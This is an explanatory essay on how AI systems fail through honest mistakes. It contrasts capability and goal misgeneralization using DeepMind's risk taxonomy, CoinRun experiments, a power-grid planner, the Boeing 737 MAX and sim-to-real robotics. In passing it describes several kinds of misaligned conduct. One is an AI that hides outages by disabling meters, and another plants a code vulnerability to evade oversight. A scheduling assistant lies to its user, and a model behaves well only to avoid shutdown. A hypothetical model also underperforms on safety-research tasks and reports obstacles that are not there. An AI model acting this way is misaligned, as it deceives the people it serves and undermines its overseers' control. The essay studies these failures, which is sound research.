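# Capability Misgeneralization and Jagged Competence: How AI Could Cause Catastrophe by Honest Mistake

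## Malign and benign failures

An AI system can do harm by pursuing a goal that nobody wanted it to have, or by pursuing the right goal without a fact or skill that the job requires. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, gives a simple example of harm through ignorance. An AI agent is trying to run a power grid as its operators intend, but it doesn't know that one transmission line needs maintenance. It overloads the line, which burns out, and customers lose power.

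### Training, policies and distribution shift

Such an agent would probably be a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train the network rather than writing its rules by hand. A training program presents it with many situations, scores its responses, and adjusts the numbers to make responses with better scores more likely. The result is a policy, the rule that the system uses to turn observations into actions. The grid agent might observe the load on each line and the output of each power station, and it might open a switch or call for more power from a particular plant.

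Training shapes the policy only through the situations it includes. Suppose engineers train the grid agent on records from a network in good repair and then install it on a network full of ageing lines. Researchers call this difference between training and use a distribution shift, and they call the new situations out-of-distribution. A high training score is weak evidence of how the policy will behave in them. The policy will still produce an action, which may be sensible or absurd, because a neural network returns some output for any input in the right format.

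Shah and colleagues do not say why their agent was unaware of the worn line. The maintenance log may never have reached the agent, in which case even an excellent policy could have made the same choice. Or the sensor readings may have shown signs of wear, but the policy gave them no weight because it had encountered no worn lines in training. In that case, the agent had the information but lacked the skill to use it.

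### Intent alignment

In both versions the agent was working towards what its operators wanted. Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the training of AI systems from human feedback, defines alignment this way. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), he calls an AI system A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." This property is commonly called intent alignment.

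Christiano's model is a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what H wants. Such an assistant can still go wrong in four ways:

- The assistant misunderstands an instruction, or is wrong about what H wants at that moment.
- The assistant does not know enough about the world, and so fails to see that an action has a bad side effect. The overloaded power line belongs here.
- The assistant does not know enough about H's preferences, and so foresees a side effect without seeing that H would mind it.
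- The assistant sets out to build an aligned AI and builds an unaligned one.

More knowledge or ability would make this person a better assistant but not, in Christiano's usage, a more aligned one, since alignment concerns only motives. In Christiano's example, A believes that H likes apples and goes out to buy some, but H prefers oranges. A still counts as aligned, because A was trying to do what H wanted and was only mistaken about what that was. An aligned system would also weigh how much the choice matters against how annoying it would be to ask H first, and it could misjudge that too.

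Christiano concedes that a broader definition would be defensible, but prefers the narrow one because the errors it leaves out seem much less urgent and probably call for quite different techniques. The drawback is that "aligned" no longer implies "safe", since a system can be aligned in this sense and still kill people through ignorance.

Christiano admits that the definition is also vague. It is unclear what "trying" means for a neural network, and one cannot infer a system's motive simply from the objective its training rewarded. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet people are not motivated to have as many descendants as possible. For very weak systems the question may not make sense, since a system that cannot recognise H can hardly be said to try to serve H.

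### When a trained system fails

In 2018, Christiano also distinguished between benign and malign failures. In a benign failure, the system performs poorly because it doesn't know how to handle a novel situation. In a malign failure, the system remains competent but pursues an unintended goal. For example, it would be a malign failure if a grid agent whose training rewarded low outage figures responded to a crisis by disabling the meters that report outages.

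"Benign" describes the direction of the harm and promises nothing about its size. Christiano compares benign failures to weaknesses in physical security or in software. The behaviour may be erratic, or an attacker may turn it to advantage, but it does not systematically push the world away from what people value. Malign failures do push in a consistent direction, towards whatever goals AI systems tend to pursue when they go wrong. Christiano therefore regards malign failures as a threat to humanity's future in their own right, whereas benign failures become such a threat only in combination with high stakes, much as human incompetence does. (Christiano thinks it neither necessary nor possible to rule out every benign failure in the worst case.)

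The boundary between malign and benign failures can blur. Suppose a system predicts a person's preferences and then searches all available strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. The prediction is slightly wrong, which is an ordinary estimation error. But the search favours strategies that score well, and some score well only because of that error. The system therefore ends up competently pursuing a goal the person does not want. Christiano accepts that in designs of this kind, incompetence does systematically work against human values.

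Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured a split that resembles Christiano's. They gave language models the same task many times over, usually at least 30, and divided the resulting error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same across attempts, and variance is the part that changes. If a model picks the same wrong answer every time, its error is all bias. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of the total error that comes from variance, which ranges from 0 (all bias) to 1 (all variance).

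Hägele and colleagues tested several models from 2025, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more inconsistent their errors became. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions but less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. They conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

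That conclusion needs some care, because scatter is not the same as honest error. If a grid agent overlooks the same worn line on every run, its error is consistent, so the measure would count all of it as bias even though the agent has no wrong goal. Wrong goals also had little chance to show up in these experiments. Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks rewarded what the designers wanted, and they worry that bias from badly specified goals would dominate in tasks that don't.

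### DeepMind's four risk areas

Shah and colleagues instead want to group harms that similar countermeasures can address, so they classify harms by which party, if any, has bad intent.

| Risk area | What happens | Main driver | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user intentionally has the AI system cause harm, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary | A hacker uses AI to attack critical infrastructure |
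| Misalignment | The AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent | The AI is an adversary | A system gives confident answers that pass human checks, though it "knows" they are wrong |
| Mistakes | The AI system causes harm without knowing that it will | The real world is complex | The overloaded power line |
| Structural risks | Harm arises among many people, organisations or AI systems, and no change to a single one would have prevented it | Incentives, culture and the like | AI systems gradually take over political and economic responsibilities |

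In the full definition, a mistake occurs when a system produces a short sequence of outputs that directly cause harm, without knowing that they would lead to harmful consequences the developer did not intend. "Short" means that the sequence ends before the surrounding society has changed much, which excludes structural risks. The user must not have asked for the harm or intended it, since that would be misuse. Whether the system knew of the harmful consequences separates a mistake from misalignment, and Shah and colleagues give "know" an unusually wide meaning.

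For Shah and colleagues, a system "knows" the reason for a harmful output if that reason is intrinsic, meaning that the system could in principle predict it. An intrinsic reason must be present somewhere in the system or its training process. The system need not be able to put the reason into words; it is enough that researchers could train a probe, a small add-on model that reads the network's internal activity, to detect it. An extrinsic reason lies in the outside world. In one of their examples, an AI system makes a joke about death to a user who, unknown to the system, is at a funeral. This is a mistake, because the joke would normally have been funny and the harm depends on a circumstance that nobody told the system about. It is also a mistake if a system designs a new chemical compound with destructive properties that it could not have foreseen.

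In *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, a shorter and looser account for general readers, DeepMind's Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) call the third area "accidents" and describe misalignment simply as the pursuit of a goal that differs from human intentions. That description is much closer to Christiano's malign failure.

The two schemes agree on the clearest cases. Shah and colleagues describe a programming system that has learned to get its code accepted rather than to write good code, and that eventually plants a vulnerability so that it can release code without oversight. Christiano would call that malign, and DeepMind calls it misalignment. The grid agent that never received the maintenance log made a mistake in DeepMind's sense, and its failure is much closer to benign than malign. The two schemes still don't match exactly in this case, because Christiano's definition depends on whether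 the situation was new, while DeepMind's depends on whether the system lacked information. The situation on the grid may have been entirely familiar apart from the one missing fact.

Christiano's test and DeepMind's scheme differ on errors that a system has learned. In the DeepMind scheme, Shah and colleagues list as misalignment a decision system that rejects loan applications disproportionately from minority groups because part of the model adjusts its evaluation to the applicant's status. Such a system may aim only to predict who will repay, so by Christiano's test it could be a well-meaning assistant with false beliefs. Shah and colleagues also count a trading system that training has led to "honestly believe" its fraudulent trades are legitimate, so in their scheme an honest belief does not rule out misalignment if training produced it.

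Taken literally, this wide sense of "know" would cover much of what Christiano calls benign. The grid agent, for example, had the sensor readings but ignored them because its training included no worn lines. Because the cause lies in its training, the failure looks intrinsic. Yet Shah and colleagues also write that mistakes come from a lack of capabilities or information. In one of their examples, an AI system took a sarcastic suggestion seriously and recommended glue for keeping cheese on pizza. They classify this as a mistake, although the system had the text and lacked only the skill to read it correctly. Incompetence in an unfamiliar situation therefore seems to belong under mistakes, but the definition does not settle this, and Shah and colleagues say that their areas overlap and leave gaps.

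Christiano and DeepMind also differ on how to classify failures that involve attackers. If someone exploits a weakness in a confused system, Christiano still counts the system's failure as benign, while DeepMind's scheme would put much of the resulting harm under misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) instead classes both "reliability challenges" and "loss of control" as malfunctions. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* gives invented information, flawed code and misleading medical advice as examples of unreliability.

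### What counts as a catastrophe

None of these distinctions measures how bad a failure is. Shah and colleagues use the term "severe harm" for an incident "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". They leave the exact threshold open and say that society should set it, but they exclude harm that happens regularly, however terrible it is for the victims. A self-driving car crash, for example, does not qualify, because fatal crashes of ordinary cars occur all the time. The most extreme severe harms are existential risks, which permanently destroy humanity.

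In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano measured existential harm by the expected fraction of humanity's potential that is lost, with no sharp line between drastic and moderate losses. Extinction is the plainest example, but anything that kept humanity from fulfilling a large part of its potential would count. Christiano guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10 or 20 percent worse in expectation, averaged over the ways things could turn out. That estimate covers systems with wrong goals, not honest mistakes.

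The difference between an accident and a catastrophe matters because it determines whether developers can safely learn from experience. For most technologies, Shah and colleagues argue, it is sensible to release the product in stages, watch for harm and then correct it. This works well for the burnt-out power line, because the operators can replace the line, find out what the agent missed and connect the agent to the maintenance records. But when the harm would be severe, developers have to prevent it from happening even once. Shah and colleagues give the example of the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and had to rule that out by calculation beforehand.

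Shah and colleagues define mistakes but then set them aside, reasoning that ordinary safety engineering makes severe harm from them unlikely. Google's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a similar focus. It sets capability levels at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm and, for some risks, a lower level for harm that is significant but not severe. These levels cover misuse in weapons development, cyberattacks and manipulation, as well as misalignment and the automation of AI research, but none is specific to mistakes.

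## Capability misgeneralization and goal misgeneralization told apart

Machine learning researchers make a distinction similar to Christiano's between benign and malign failures, but they apply it specifically to policies that do well in training and then badly after a distribution shift. The failure is capability misgeneralization if the policy has become incompetent, and goal misgeneralization if it is still competent but works towards something its developers did not intend. The clearest examples come from simple video games, where researchers can change one feature of the world and watch what the policy does.

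### Two ways to fail at a video game

In the platform game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level, jumps over obstacles, dodges enemies and collects a coin. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play it by reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for what it achieves. Agents earned 10 points for collecting the coin and nothing for anything else. Throughout training, the coin was at the far right of the level, next to a wall.

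Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agents still cleared the obstacles and dodged the enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. They had apparently learned to move right, which had earned as many points during training as going for the coin.

Langosco and colleagues' slides on the same work describe a different change that produces a capability failure. When the researchers alter the contrast of the picture the agent receives, the agent is helpless in a game it used to play well. In their measurements, they counted a capability failure when an agent died or got stuck, so that it reached neither the coin nor the end of the level.

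More varied training largely corrected the wrong goal. When 2 percent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, agents missed the coin far less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later find coins anywhere in it.

Langosco and colleagues also built a maze with keys and locked chests. Opening a chest earned a reward and used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was a good strategy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were now useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the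 screen. An observer who saw only that part would probably call the agent incompetent, but the rest of its play suggests that it made a perceptual error while pursuing the wrong goal.

### Three definitions

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) informally defines both terms for a policy that acts in desirable ways on its training distribution. The policy shows capability misgeneralization if it acts incompetently outside that distribution, and goal misgeneralization if its behaviour there "competently advances a high-level goal, but not the intended one". These definitions don't specify how to establish that a policy has a goal.

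Langosco and colleagues answer with a statistical comparison. They record a trajectory, the sequence of states a policy passes through and the actions it takes, and ask which of two hypotheses makes that sequence more probable. One hypothesis is that the policy is an "agent" pursuing some reward function R. The other is that it is a "device", a rule that maps situations to actions without aiming at anything. Writing τ for the trajectory, d for a particular device and η for the probability given to each R or d in advance, the two quantities are:

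p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d)

A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over its trajectories there. Langosco and colleagues calculated both quantities for a small grid in which a policy must reach a goal square. A lower figure in the middle columns means the hypothesis explains the policy's movements better.

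| Policy's behaviour in the new situation | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to where the goal used to be | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Knows one memorised route and moves at random elsewhere | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |

The comparison identifies the policy that has lost its capability. The successful policy and the one with the wrong goal both clearly pursue a goal, so the definition relies on low reward to tell them apart. Langosco and colleagues concede that outside a toy grid, it is hard to assign each objective a prior probability, and the sums soon become too large to compute.

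Shah and colleagues, in their 2022 paper, wanted a definition for any learning system, whether or not its training uses rewards. They call a model capable of a task in some setting if developers can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with teaching it from scratch. The tuning might consist of a better prompt or a little extra training. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does that task well without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization then requires that, in the test setting:

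- the model has the capabilities needed for the intended goal;
- its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal;
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

Shah and colleagues disagree with Langosco and colleagues mainly over the condition about capability. If a CoinRun level put the coin on a ledge too high for the agent to jump to, the agent might run expertly past the coin to the end. Langosco and colleagues' definition would make this goal misgeneralization, because the agent gets low reward while clearly acting toward a goal. Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure, because the agent could not have reached the coin whatever goal it was pursuing.

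The two papers also differ over systems that only classify. Shah and colleagues describe an algorithm that was more likely to label a skin lesion malignant if the image contained a ruler. They suggest reading this as competent pursuit of the goal "detect rulers", though one could equally say the algorithm was bad at detecting tumours. Langosco and colleagues think capabilities and goals are hard to separate in such systems, and they confine their definition to reinforcement learning. There, the capability is roughly understanding how the environment works, and the goal is roughly understanding the reward.

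None of the formal conditions requires the network to represent a goal internally. Shah and colleagues say that their definition needs no internal representation and no "desire". Ngo and colleagues add a concept of internally represented goals, which a policy has if it consistently chooses behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to favoured outcomes.

A purely behavioural definition has trouble with trivial goals. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. One could describe that as skilful pursuit of the goal "stay near the top of the map". Shah and colleagues avoid this by requiring that the task in their examples be non-trivial, but deciding what is trivial takes judgment. When they instead replaced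 the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following it and accumulated penalties, even though it could observe each one. Saying that this agent has the goal of following its partner is useful because it lets us predict where the agent will go next.

Goal misgeneralization can even explain behaviour that looks stupid. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which it had to ask a user for the values of two unknowns before doing a sum. When they then gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it first asked "What's 6?" and gave the correct result after the user answered. It could do the arithmetic, but it had picked up the goal of asking at least one question first.

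Both formal definitions also exclude failures in which the developers rewarded the wrong thing. Langosco and colleagues point out that in such cases the system scores well on the reward it was given, whereas a system with a misgeneralized goal scores badly. Investigators may need the training history to tell which happened. Shah and colleagues suggested that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chatbot, explained how to shoplift because of goal misgeneralization. But they noted that OpenAI had told its human raters to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so the raters may simply have preferred such answers.

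### A planner with two parts

Ngo and colleagues use the example of a policy that plans with two learned models to explain why the distinction matters. The transition model, p(next state | state, action), predicts which state an action will lead to. The reward model, p(reward | state), predicts how good that state will be. The policy scores each action by multiplying the probability of each possible next state by its predicted reward and adding up the products, then takes the action with the highest score.

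Suppose that such a planner runs the power grid, and that demand is about to peak. All the numbers here are invented. It has three options:

- It can send the power over an old line. There is a 70 percent chance that supply holds, which is worth 10, and a 30 percent chance that the line burns out, which is worth −20. The true value of this option is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1.
- It can start an expensive reserve plant. Supply is certain to hold, and after subtracting the cost the result is worth 6.
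- It can cut off one district together with the meters that report outages there. Customers lose power, so the result is worth −20 whether or not the meters report it.

The planner begins with a crude transition model trained only on lines in good repair. The model gives the old line a 98 percent chance of holding, for a score of 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × (−20) = 9.4. The planner therefore uses the old line and gets a true value of only 1. Engineers then repair this capability failure by correcting the model's probabilities. The old line's score drops to 1, so the planner starts the reserve plant, and the true value rises to 6.

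Now suppose that the reward model is wrong too. The engineers scored its training examples by whether customers really had power. But in every example the meters reported each power cut, so the model learned to give −20 when the meters report an outage and 10, minus any extra cost, when they don't. These scores are correct in familiar cases. If the planner cuts off the district, there is a 90 percent chance that the meters will stop reporting, but the crude transition model puts that chance at only 40 percent.

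| Action | True value | Sound reward model: crude → improved transitions | Wrong reward model: crude → improved transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the old line | 1 | 9.4 → 1 | 9.4 → 1 |
| Start the reserve plant | 6 | 6 → 6 | 6 → 6 |
| Cut off the district and its meters | −20 | −20 → −20 | −8 → 7 |

With the wrong reward model, the improved planner cuts off the district because that plan now has the highest score, 7. Improving the planner therefore lowers the true value from 1 to −20, whereas it raised it from 1 to 6 under the correct reward model. The crude planner had the same wrong goal but was not capable enough to achieve it.

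Better predictions usually make a system more reliable, but Ngo and colleagues argue that they can make outcomes worse when the goal is wrong. Engineers can't always check whether the predictions or the goal are at fault, because many policies are a single network with no separate transition and reward models. Ngo and colleagues considered it an open question how far such networks plan towards goals internally.

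### Robustness in two dimensions

Either of the planner's models can be good while the other is bad, so it helps to treat robustness as two separate quantities. Capability robustness is how well a policy keeps its skills after a distribution shift, and goal robustness is how well it keeps pursuing the intended goal. The CoinRun agent that runs past a moved coin has high capability robustness but low goal robustness. Langosco and colleagues credit Hubinger and colleagues (2019) and Vladimir Mikulik (2019) as perhaps the first to make this distinction explicitly.

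Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, put the relation into a formula in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020):

intent alignment ∧ capability robustness → alignment

The symbol ∧ means "and". Intent alignment here means that a system's behaviour reflects an objective aligned with what humans want, and capability robustness means that the system pursues that objective effectively even outside its training distribution. A system with both will take aligned actions, which is a stronger outcome than alignment in Christiano's sense.

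If a system acts badly, at least one of the two conditions must have failed, but the formula does not show which. Good conduct does not prove that both held. The crude planner with the wrong reward model, for example, left the district connected only because it underestimated its chances of silencing the meters.

An agent's goal is also harder to observe than its capabilities, because where the agent goes gives some evidence of its goal only if it has kept its skills. If a change in contrast leaves a CoinRun agent stuck, its behaviour doesn't show whether it would have gone for the coin or the wall.

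### Slightly wrong preferences and a good search

Christiano's awkward case, the search for a plan that best satisfies slightly wrong predicted preferences, falls on the boundary between capability and goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues give a small example of the same type. An assistant learns from Alice's past choices how to book flights for her. It scores each flight by weighting its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three, and stops most of all.

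Alice once chose a non-stop night flight that cost 7 over a one-stop night flight at 4 and a one-stop day flight at 8. Under her true weights, the three flights score −10, −12 and −13. But weights of 1 for cost, −5 for stops and 2 for night flights, which imply that Alice likes expensive night flights, also put her choice first, with scores of 9, 1 and 3. Both sets of weights also fit her other recorded choice, and the assistant happens to learn the wrong set.

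The assistant is now offered two non-stop flights, a day flight that costs 4 and a night flight that costs 9. Alice would score them −4 and −12, but the assistant scores them 4 and 11 and books the night flight. If it searches more widely and finds a non-stop night flight that costs 20, it will score that flight 22 while Alice would score it −23, so the wider search makes the result worse. The error in the weights is bigger than the one Christiano had in mind, but nothing in the recorded choices exposed it.

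Shah and colleagues classify this as goal misgeneralization because the assistant is capable of booking the right flights but consistently pursues something other than what Alice wants. Developers could make it book the right ones by changing three numbers. Yet one can also describe those numbers as the assistant's beliefs about Alice. On that description, it is trying to help her but is mistaken about what she wants, like Christiano's well-meaning helper who buys apples for someone who prefers oranges.

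The two descriptions predict different responses to a correction. If the weights are beliefs, telling the assistant that Alice hates night flights should change its bookings. If they are a goal, the assistant may understand her preference and keep booking them anyway. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant that was trained before the COVID-19 pandemic and learned the goal of arranging meetings in restaurants. When Alice asks for a video call because she doesn't want to get sick, it falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch the virus. A system that accepts correction can also do damage, but people have a chance to stop it once they notice. The preference-search case therefore seems closer to an honest mistake while the system accepts correction, and closer to a wrong goal when it doesn't.

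### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, and in March 2019 another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed near Addis Ababa. The two crashes killed 346 people. In both, an automatic function called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because a sensor falsely indicated that the nose was too high.

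Boeing had added MCAS because the new model's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled when the nose was high relative to the oncoming air. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian authorities' final report on the Lion Air crash, describes how MCAS worked. The system operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. If the measured angle between the wing and the airflow exceeded a threshold, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to lower the nose. Pilots could stop or reverse this with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS acted again.

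The aircraft had a sensor for this angle on each side, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight. Before the Lion Air crash, mechanics had installed a replacement sensor that was misaligned by about 21 degrees, most likely because a repair shop had calibrated it incorrectly. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), from the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, records more than 20 automatic nose-down commands in about the last six minutes of that flight. On the Ethiopian flight, the left sensor read 59 degrees higher than the right. The investigators disagree about why. The NTSB says in its comments on Ethiopia's final report that a foreign object, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane. But the Ethiopian investigation also attributed the loss of control to false data from a single sensor, according to *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa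 Ethiopia, 2019*, an entry in the aviation safety reference SKYbrary.

So MCAS did what its designers had specified, but based on a false measurement. The case resembles the grid agent that never received the maintenance log, except that the missing information was on board, in the other sensor. Boeing's corrections fit this reading, since they left the purpose of MCAS unchanged. KNKT reports that the revised software compares both sensors and stays inactive if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It also acts only once for each high reading and can no longer command more than pilots can counteract by pulling back on the control column. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2022), likewise begins its list of safety issues with the single sensor, the repeated commands and how much control MCAS had over the tail.

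There are good objections to using this case. MCAS was a fixed rule, not AI. It learned nothing, so it had no training distribution to leave, and it was "trying" to help only in a figurative sense. One can also deny that it was aligned, because its designers would surely have wanted it to ignore a broken sensor. If the sensor counts as part of the system, the system did not do what they intended. Much of the fault also lay in human judgments about the design. KNKT found that Boeing had not simulated a false sensor reading in its hazard tests, and had assumed that repeated activations would be no worse than a single one because pilots would correct each of them.

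The objection that MCAS did not learn its behavior is right, so it is only an analogy for capability misgeneralization. The objection that it was not aligned assumes that aligned systems never act on false information, a definition closer to what Christiano's critics would call safety. Under his narrower definition of alignment, the case shows that a machine can pursue the goal its designers intended and still kill people.

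The MCAS case also shows a weakness in judging failures by behaviour. Unlike the CoinRun agent, which false inputs left helpless, MCAS looked purposeful when its inputs were false. Someone who saw only the tail's movements would see a persistent, coordinated effort to push the nose down against the pilots' resistance. Using a test like Langosco and colleagues', they might well conclude that the system was an agent with the wrong goal.

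The pilots also had little information. KNKT notes that the flight manuals did not mention MCAS, and the faulty sensor set off several other warnings at once. On the same Lion Air aircraft's flight the previous day, the crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem. According to the NTSB, the captain cut electric power to the tail's trim motor, switched it back on, and cut it again when the problem returned almost immediately. The crew landed safely without learning that a false sensor reading was the cause.

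### Underperformance that looks like inability

A competent system can also appear incompetent. Suppose a language model completes 20 percent of a set of coding tasks when the prompt describes them as safety research, and 30 percent of the same tasks when the prompt describes them as research to make AI more capable. In some of the safety runs, it abandons a working solution and reports an obstacle that doesn't exist.

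Testers who saw only the 20 percent score would correctly conclude that the tasks are hard for the model, which fails 70 percent of them even with the other prompt. But rewording the prompt raises its score from 20 to 30 percent, so lack of skill cannot explain all of its failures with the first prompt. Shah and colleagues count a model as capable of a task if a better prompt can elicit it, and by that standard the model can do more of these tasks than its 20 percent score suggests.

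The comparison does not show why. The model may have learned to avoid such work, or the wording of the prompt may confuse it. The imaginary obstacles make confusion less likely, though a confused model could misjudge its own working solution. To call the case goal misgeneralization, testers would still have to find another goal that the model's behaviour consistently serves.

### What behaviour can reveal

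Good behaviour in training gives researchers little evidence about which failure will follow. Shah and colleagues imagine two highly capable models that behave identically throughout training. One does the task as intended, and the other has a different goal but knows that its developers will shut it down if it misbehaves. Researchers have to find a situation in which these models would act differently to tell them apart.

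Such situations are easy to build in CoinRun. Agents trained on the standard game still earned some points when the coin was moved. To test whether the agents were seeking the coin, Shah and colleagues made it invisible. The agents earned nearly the same, so they had mostly been bumping into it by accident. Langosco and colleagues tested whether their agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level or simply to the right. They let it pass through the wall, and it kept going all 114 times it got there.

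Experiments like these can rule out a suspected goal but cannot identify the true one, because many goals fit any finite record of behavior. Shah and colleagues note that changing one of the flight assistant's learned weights from 1 to 0.999 would not change any of the bookings in their example. A capability, by contrast, is easier to confirm than to rule out. A single unaided success on a hard task is good evidence that the system has the skill, but repeated failure may mean only that nobody has found the right prompt or that the system is holding back.

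Looking inside the network can help, though it may not give a single answer. Langosco and colleagues' agent had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated how many points each situation was likely to bring. The critic gave its highest estimates to positions just in front of the wall, but the actor ran straight through the wall. Researchers who had read only the critic's estimates would have identified a goal that the agent did not act on.

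## Controllers that fail outside their training conditions

The CoinRun agents failed in a simulation that researchers could change and restart at will. Engineers also use simulation to train controllers, the policies that steer robots, vehicles and other machines, but they then run them on physical machines. The physical world differs from the simulation in ways that nobody chose, and a controller's errors there can break things or hurt people.

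### From the simulator to the machine

Suppose engineers want a robot arm to push boxes along a table so that each one stops on a mark half a metre away. They first train a neural network, called the policy, in a simulator that calculates how the arm, box and table move. The policy receives a simulated camera image and the simulated positions of the arm's joints, and it outputs motor commands. The simulator calculates where everything will be a few milliseconds later and sends new observations to the policy, which responds with new commands. When the box stops, the training program scores the push by how close the box is to the mark and adjusts the network accordingly. The simulated arm can make millions of pushes without wearing out a motor. After training, the engineers copy the network to the real arm, where real cameras and motors replace the simulated ones.

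Roboticists call the loss of performance at this last step the sim-to-real gap, or the reality gap. A wrong physical constant is enough to cause one. If a box leaves the arm at speed v, it slides a distance of

d = v² / (2μg)

where μ is the friction coefficient and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². If the simulator sets μ to 0.3, the policy learns to release the box at about 1.7 metres per second, and the box slides half a metre. But if the real table is smoother, with a μ of 0.2, the same push sends the box 75 centimetres. If the table ends after 60 centimetres, the box lands on the floor, although the policy made exactly the push that had scored well in training.

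Friction is only one of the things a simulator can get wrong:

- **Mass.** A heavier box gains less speed from the same push and stops short of the mark.
- **Sensor noise.** A real camera may place the box a centimetre to the left of where it is, so the arm pushes it off-centre and it spins.
- **Delay.** If images reach the policy 50 milliseconds late, a box moving at 1.7 metres per second is already 8.5 centimetres ahead of its position in the image.
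- **Missing events.** Someone may spill water on the table or reach across it. If the simulator never produces such an event, the policy gets no practice with it, however long the training lasts.

Training can also teach a policy to rely on the simulator's errors. Suppose a bug makes simulated boxes slide perfectly straight when the arm hits them on one corner. Those pushes score well, so the policy learns to make them, but they fail on a real table. Christiano's preference search fails in much the same way.

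### How small errors compound

A controller that keeps watching the box can correct some of its errors. But a policy may have learned to correct only the kinds of errors it met in training. This is a particular problem in imitation learning, where a policy learns to copy what an expert did in recorded situations. A good human driver stays near the middle of the lane, so recordings of that driver contain few examples of steering back from the edge. A policy that learns from them may steer slightly wrong and drift to one side. It has seen fewer examples of driving there, so it is more likely to make another error, which can take it somewhere even less familiar.

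Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how bad this can get. Suppose a task takes T steps, and each step has a cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Let ε be the probability that the learner acts differently from the expert, averaged over the situations that the expert encounters. Then

learner's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + εT²

With an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, the expected extra cost would be 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 if each error affected only the step on which it happened. The bound allows up to 0.001 × 100² = 10, a hundred times as much.

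The extra cost can reach 10. Because ε is an average, the learner could have a 10 percent chance of an error on the first step and no chance of one on the expert's later steps. If an error on the first step puts the car in a ditch for the rest of the drive, each of the 100 steps costs 1, and the expected cost is 0.1 × 100 = 10. If the risk is the same on every step and the car still never recovers, the expected cost is about 5. On a longer task of 1,000 steps, the extra cost would be 1 without compounding, but the bound is 1,000, the cost of failing on every step.

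The bound describes the worst case. Actual performance can be better, because lanes are wider than cars and even a mediocre policy can recover from many small errors. But a policy with a low error rate on recorded data can still perform very poorly once it is in control, because the recordings show only the situations the expert got into.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed collecting training data from the situations the learner itself gets into. Their algorithm, DAgger, starts with a policy trained on the expert's demonstrations. That policy then drives, sometimes sharing control with the expert, and the training program records the situations it reaches. The expert supplies the correct action for each one, including those at the edge of the lane. The program adds these examples to all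 the earlier ones, trains a new policy on the whole collection, and repeats the cycle. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) contrasts this with most reinforcement learning methods, which fit only fresh data.

The error rate now applies to the situations the learner actually reaches. At a rate of 0.001, the learner makes about 0.1 errors in 100 steps, including any it makes while recovering from earlier ones. Suppose an expert who took over right after any error could limit the extra cost of that error to 5. The total extra cost is then at most 5 × 0.001 × 100 = 0.5. Over 1,000 steps it is at most 5, compared with 1,000 under the earlier bound. The new bound grows in proportion to the number of steps rather than its square.

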